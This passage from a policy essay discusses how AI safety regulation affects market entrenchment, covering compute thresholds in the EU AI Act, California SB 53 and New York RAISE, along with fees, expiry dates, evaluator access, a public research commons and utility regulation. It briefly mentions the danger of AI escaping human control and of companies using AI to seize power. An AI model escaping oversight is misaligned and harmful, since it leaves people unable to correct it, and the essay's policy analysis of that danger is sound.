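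Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex in April that tens of models would soon pass the European threshold, which dates from 2023. The law requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. A developer can try to show that its model is not among the most capable, but preparing that argument takes time and legal work, and the full duties apply until the Commission accepts it.

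The EU has made some other rules easier for small companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes amendments, in force since 27 July, that simplify their documentation. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the amendments did not change or delay the duties on developers of general-purpose models.

California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Now the legislature has to make any change, which reduces officials' discretion but makes an outdated threshold more likely to stay in place.

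Raising a threshold also reduces safety, because a model that falls behind the leaders can remain just as dangerous. If a model trained with 10²⁶ operations can help an amateur make a biological weapon in 2026, it can still do so in 2030. Thresholds for duties that address such specific dangers should therefore depend on what a model can do. A threshold that rises over time suits duties that concern the frontier itself, such as reporting on automated AI research.

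### Costs that grow with computing power

A government can make the whole regulatory burden grow with the size of the training run instead of setting a single threshold. This protects the low-budget followers that a fixed compliance cost would drive out. Belfield argues that developers capable of enormous training runs can also handle scrutiny, and that compliance would be a small fraction of their spending. Only a few companies could do such runs, and only once or twice a year.

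Writing in September 2024, he said explicitly that his proposals depend on computing power continuing to drive progress. Better algorithms, or training spread over many smaller sites, would weaken the proposals, and a charge on computing power would encourage developers to look for both. That might help competition, but regulators would be watching large data centres while capable models came from elsewhere.

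Fines and fees can also scale with revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 0.2 per cent for one just above New York's revenue threshold. Such a fine would deter neither company much, and it is a heavier burden on the smaller one. Morrison Foerster notes that the March amendment cut New York's maximum fines to a tenth of their previous level. A European fine of 3 per cent takes the same proportion of revenue from both companies.

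New York will also charge large developers a pro rata share of its new oversight office's running costs. The effect on entrants depends on how the state divides the bill. Suppose the office costs $20 million a year and supervises five companies with combined revenue of $40 billion, the smallest of which has revenue of $500 million. If the state divided the bill equally, each company would pay $4 million, or 0.8 per cent of the smallest company's revenue. If the state divided it by revenue, the smallest company would pay $250,000, or 0.05 per cent. The office would have the same budget either way, so safety would not suffer.

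In his paper, Belfield suggests letting companies accumulate advanced chips only if they accept oversight, and eventually moving frontier training into a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. Governments would fold the remaining projects into this partnership. The same measurements of computing power that could help a regulator spare small developers could equally help a state that wants only one large developer.

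### Expiry dates

An expiry date limits how long a mistaken rule can last, but whether it limits entrenchment depends on when the damage happens. The invented rule discussed earlier removes 0.2 points of catastrophic risk a year. Suppose concentration is as bad as a catastrophe. If followers leave slowly, the rule might add 0.1 points to the chance of lasting concentration in its first year, 0.2 in its second and 0.3 in its third. Renewing it for a third year would then add more harm than it removed, so an expiry date after two years would be a good idea.

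But compliance costs may drive followers out at the start. If the rule adds a full point in its first year and nothing later, it needs five years of safety benefits to offset that. If it expired after two years, the public would be left with all of the entrenchment but less than half of the safety benefits, unless the followers came back as readily as small website vendors did after Europe's privacy law.

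When a rule comes up for renewal, a company that has profited from it can afford to lobby for an extension, while the entrants the rule kept out may no longer exist to oppose one. Automatic expiry puts the burden of winning renewal on the rule's supporters. That helps if the rule mostly protects incumbents, but a distracted legislature could also let an effective rule lapse.

Congress has considered an expiry date for a different purpose. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting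 the development of AI models". One safety group thought the plan did too little about those risks.

The bar on state laws in that draft expires after three years, so the states could regulate again if the federal duties proved weak or suited the largest companies. Until then, the country would lack whatever protection laws like SB 53 and RAISE provided. Developers would also have to prepare for many different state laws returning at once, which is easier for companies with large legal departments.

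### A legal right to look inside

Giving evaluators a right of access reduces the harm from weaker checks and makes regulators less dependent on what companies choose to tell them. It is also the most important remedy if companies are already entrenched, when they are least likely to grant access voluntarily.

The American state laws do not go that far. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it uses outside evaluators and to disclose how much they took part in assessing a model, but it does not give any evaluator a right of access. A company may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must explain why and keep the unredacted version for five years, which at least preserves evidence for a later investigation.

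The Commission's rights are much stronger. It can evaluate models even before release, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Europe had already enacted much of what Amodei asked for in September. But the unit that would do the evaluating had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It could assign nine people to each company if it had four to watch, but only about one to each model if thirty models were above an outdated threshold. A threshold set too low can therefore weaken checks on the leaders as well as burden the followers.

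In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes compulsory outside testing for models above a threshold of computing power. Evaluators would assess the dangers of hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Officials could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these four areas, and there would be protections against political favouritism.

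The limits on officials would help with the discretion problem, provided a court could enforce them. The effect on entrants would depend on who paid for testing. If each test cost $20 million, a public fund could pay for developers below a revenue threshold, so that a small developer's dangerous model would be tested without bankrupting the developer. Where the public can afford it, this seems better than an exemption because it keeps the safety benefit. If the fund also chose the evaluator, small developers couldn't shop around for the most lenient one.

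Giving outside evaluators access to a company's unreleased models also creates safety risks. Each evaluator is another person whom a thief or a foreign government might target, and an approving report can make the company's staff or customers less alert. Evaluators need the same security as the company's own researchers, which is expensive and favours a few large evaluators.

A power to block models also makes errors in the test more harmful. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted such a power, along with a duty of care for AI companies and an override of state laws. A right to inspect models can exist without a power to block them. Cotra argues that nobody has yet agreed on how to measure the danger of AI escaping human control. When a danger has no agreed measure, a right to inspect and publish is easier to justify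 than a power to forbid.

### Public computing power and a research commons

Governments can also lower the cost of entry directly. SB 53 addresses concentration in computing power by creating a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing that is, for now, only a plan. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* explains that the consortium must report by 1 January 2027 and will then dissolve, and that this part of the law operates only if the legislature funds it.

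Konwinski wants a much larger project, a research commons where scientists from many institutions could work at the frontier without joining a private company. It would need frontier-scale computing power, access to the best models, skilled support staff, and money from governments, philanthropists and companies. He points out that universities produced many of the ideas behind modern AI but can hardly use the systems built on them.

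Konwinski's example is the early internet, whose designers chose open protocols when telecommunications companies would have preferred closed networks. The comparison is encouraging but only partly apt. A protocol costs almost nothing to copy, whereas he says a new frontier model costs billions. A few companies also came to dominate search and social media even though the internet was open. Shared tests, tools and safety methods resemble protocols more than frontier models do.

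Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons will not match the largest companies' budgets. He hopes limited resources will push its researchers towards designs, alignment techniques and evaluations that the companies overlook. If so, the commons would help most by restoring safety innovation and academic checks lost to entrenchment. It would do little to stop a company with a far stronger private model from seizing power.

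Goldstein and Salib doubt that government-funded companies or a state-run developer would achieve much, because private investors already invest heavily in AI and developers compete for the same scarce researchers. Their doubt applies much more to building models than to studying them. A budget of $1 billion might pay for one frontier model that is out of date within months, or for a thousand safety projects at $1 million each. Direct preference optimisation and AI control, for example, came from groups that built no frontier models.

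The safety risk of a commons depends on what the public money pays for. A commons that trained powerful models and released their weights would add another developer to the race, and nobody could recall a model that proved dangerous. One that gave vetted researchers secure access to existing models would add little risk, but it would depend on the leading companies being willing to share them, unless the law required it.

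### Regulate the leaders like utilities, or leave the market alone

Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) goes well beyond adjusting safety rules. According to Goldstein and Salib, it proposes that governments consider regulating AI companies' prices and products as they regulate a utility's, financing competitors or a public option, and imposing democratic governance. Narechania and Sitaraman want action now, because waiting would ignore harms that are already happening and a fully consolidated monopolist would be better able to resist regulation.

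Goldstein and Salib advise doing "nothing, at least for now", even if AI comes to look like a natural monopoly. They object most strongly to utility regulation, in which the state accepts a dominant company and controls its prices and quality. The state would have to specify what good AI looks like, and the leading experts disagree about how to build it. Goldstein and Salib think the only way to find out is to let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. They also point out that two parts of the antimonopoly programme conflict, since utility regulation manages a monopoly while public funding for rivals is meant to break it.

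Price controls would do very little about the harms that concern critics of entrenchment. A duty to serve everyone on published terms would do more, because it would limit a company's power to decide who may use its models. But that duty would conflict with safety when a company withholds hacking abilities from people it has not vetted. A company that the state recognises as a utility is also about as entrenched as a company can be, and officials depend on it to keep the service running.

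Goldstein and Salib base their case for waiting on prices, quality and innovation. They say much less about discretion or seizures of power, so a reader could accept their economics and still want evaluators inside the leading companies. Leaving the market alone also doesn't settle what to do about safety rules. A government that imposes a costly testing duty is already affecting who can compete, and paying an entrant's testing costs may only undo that effect.

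The strongest evidence for leaving the market alone would be new companies joining the leading group, followers staying only a few months behind, and customers switching quickly to better models. Small developers would also have to survive the introduction of SB 53 and RAISE. Evidence for the antimonopoly programme would include leaders keeping their customers after a rival overtakes them, profits on older abilities persisting after followers match them, and a growing gap between the leaders' internal models and anything outsiders can use. Proof that customers cannot leave would favour requiring companies to serve them fairly. If promising entrants failed only because they lacked chips, that would favour public funding.

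The case for waiting also assumes that governments will still be able to act later. Narechania and Sitaraman's warning is most serious if the decisive change happens inside the companies, where prices and public benchmarks would not reveal it. SB 53 and RAISE require large developers to send regulators confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Regulators could also ask these companies how far their internal models are ahead of the ones they sell, without raising the cost of entry.
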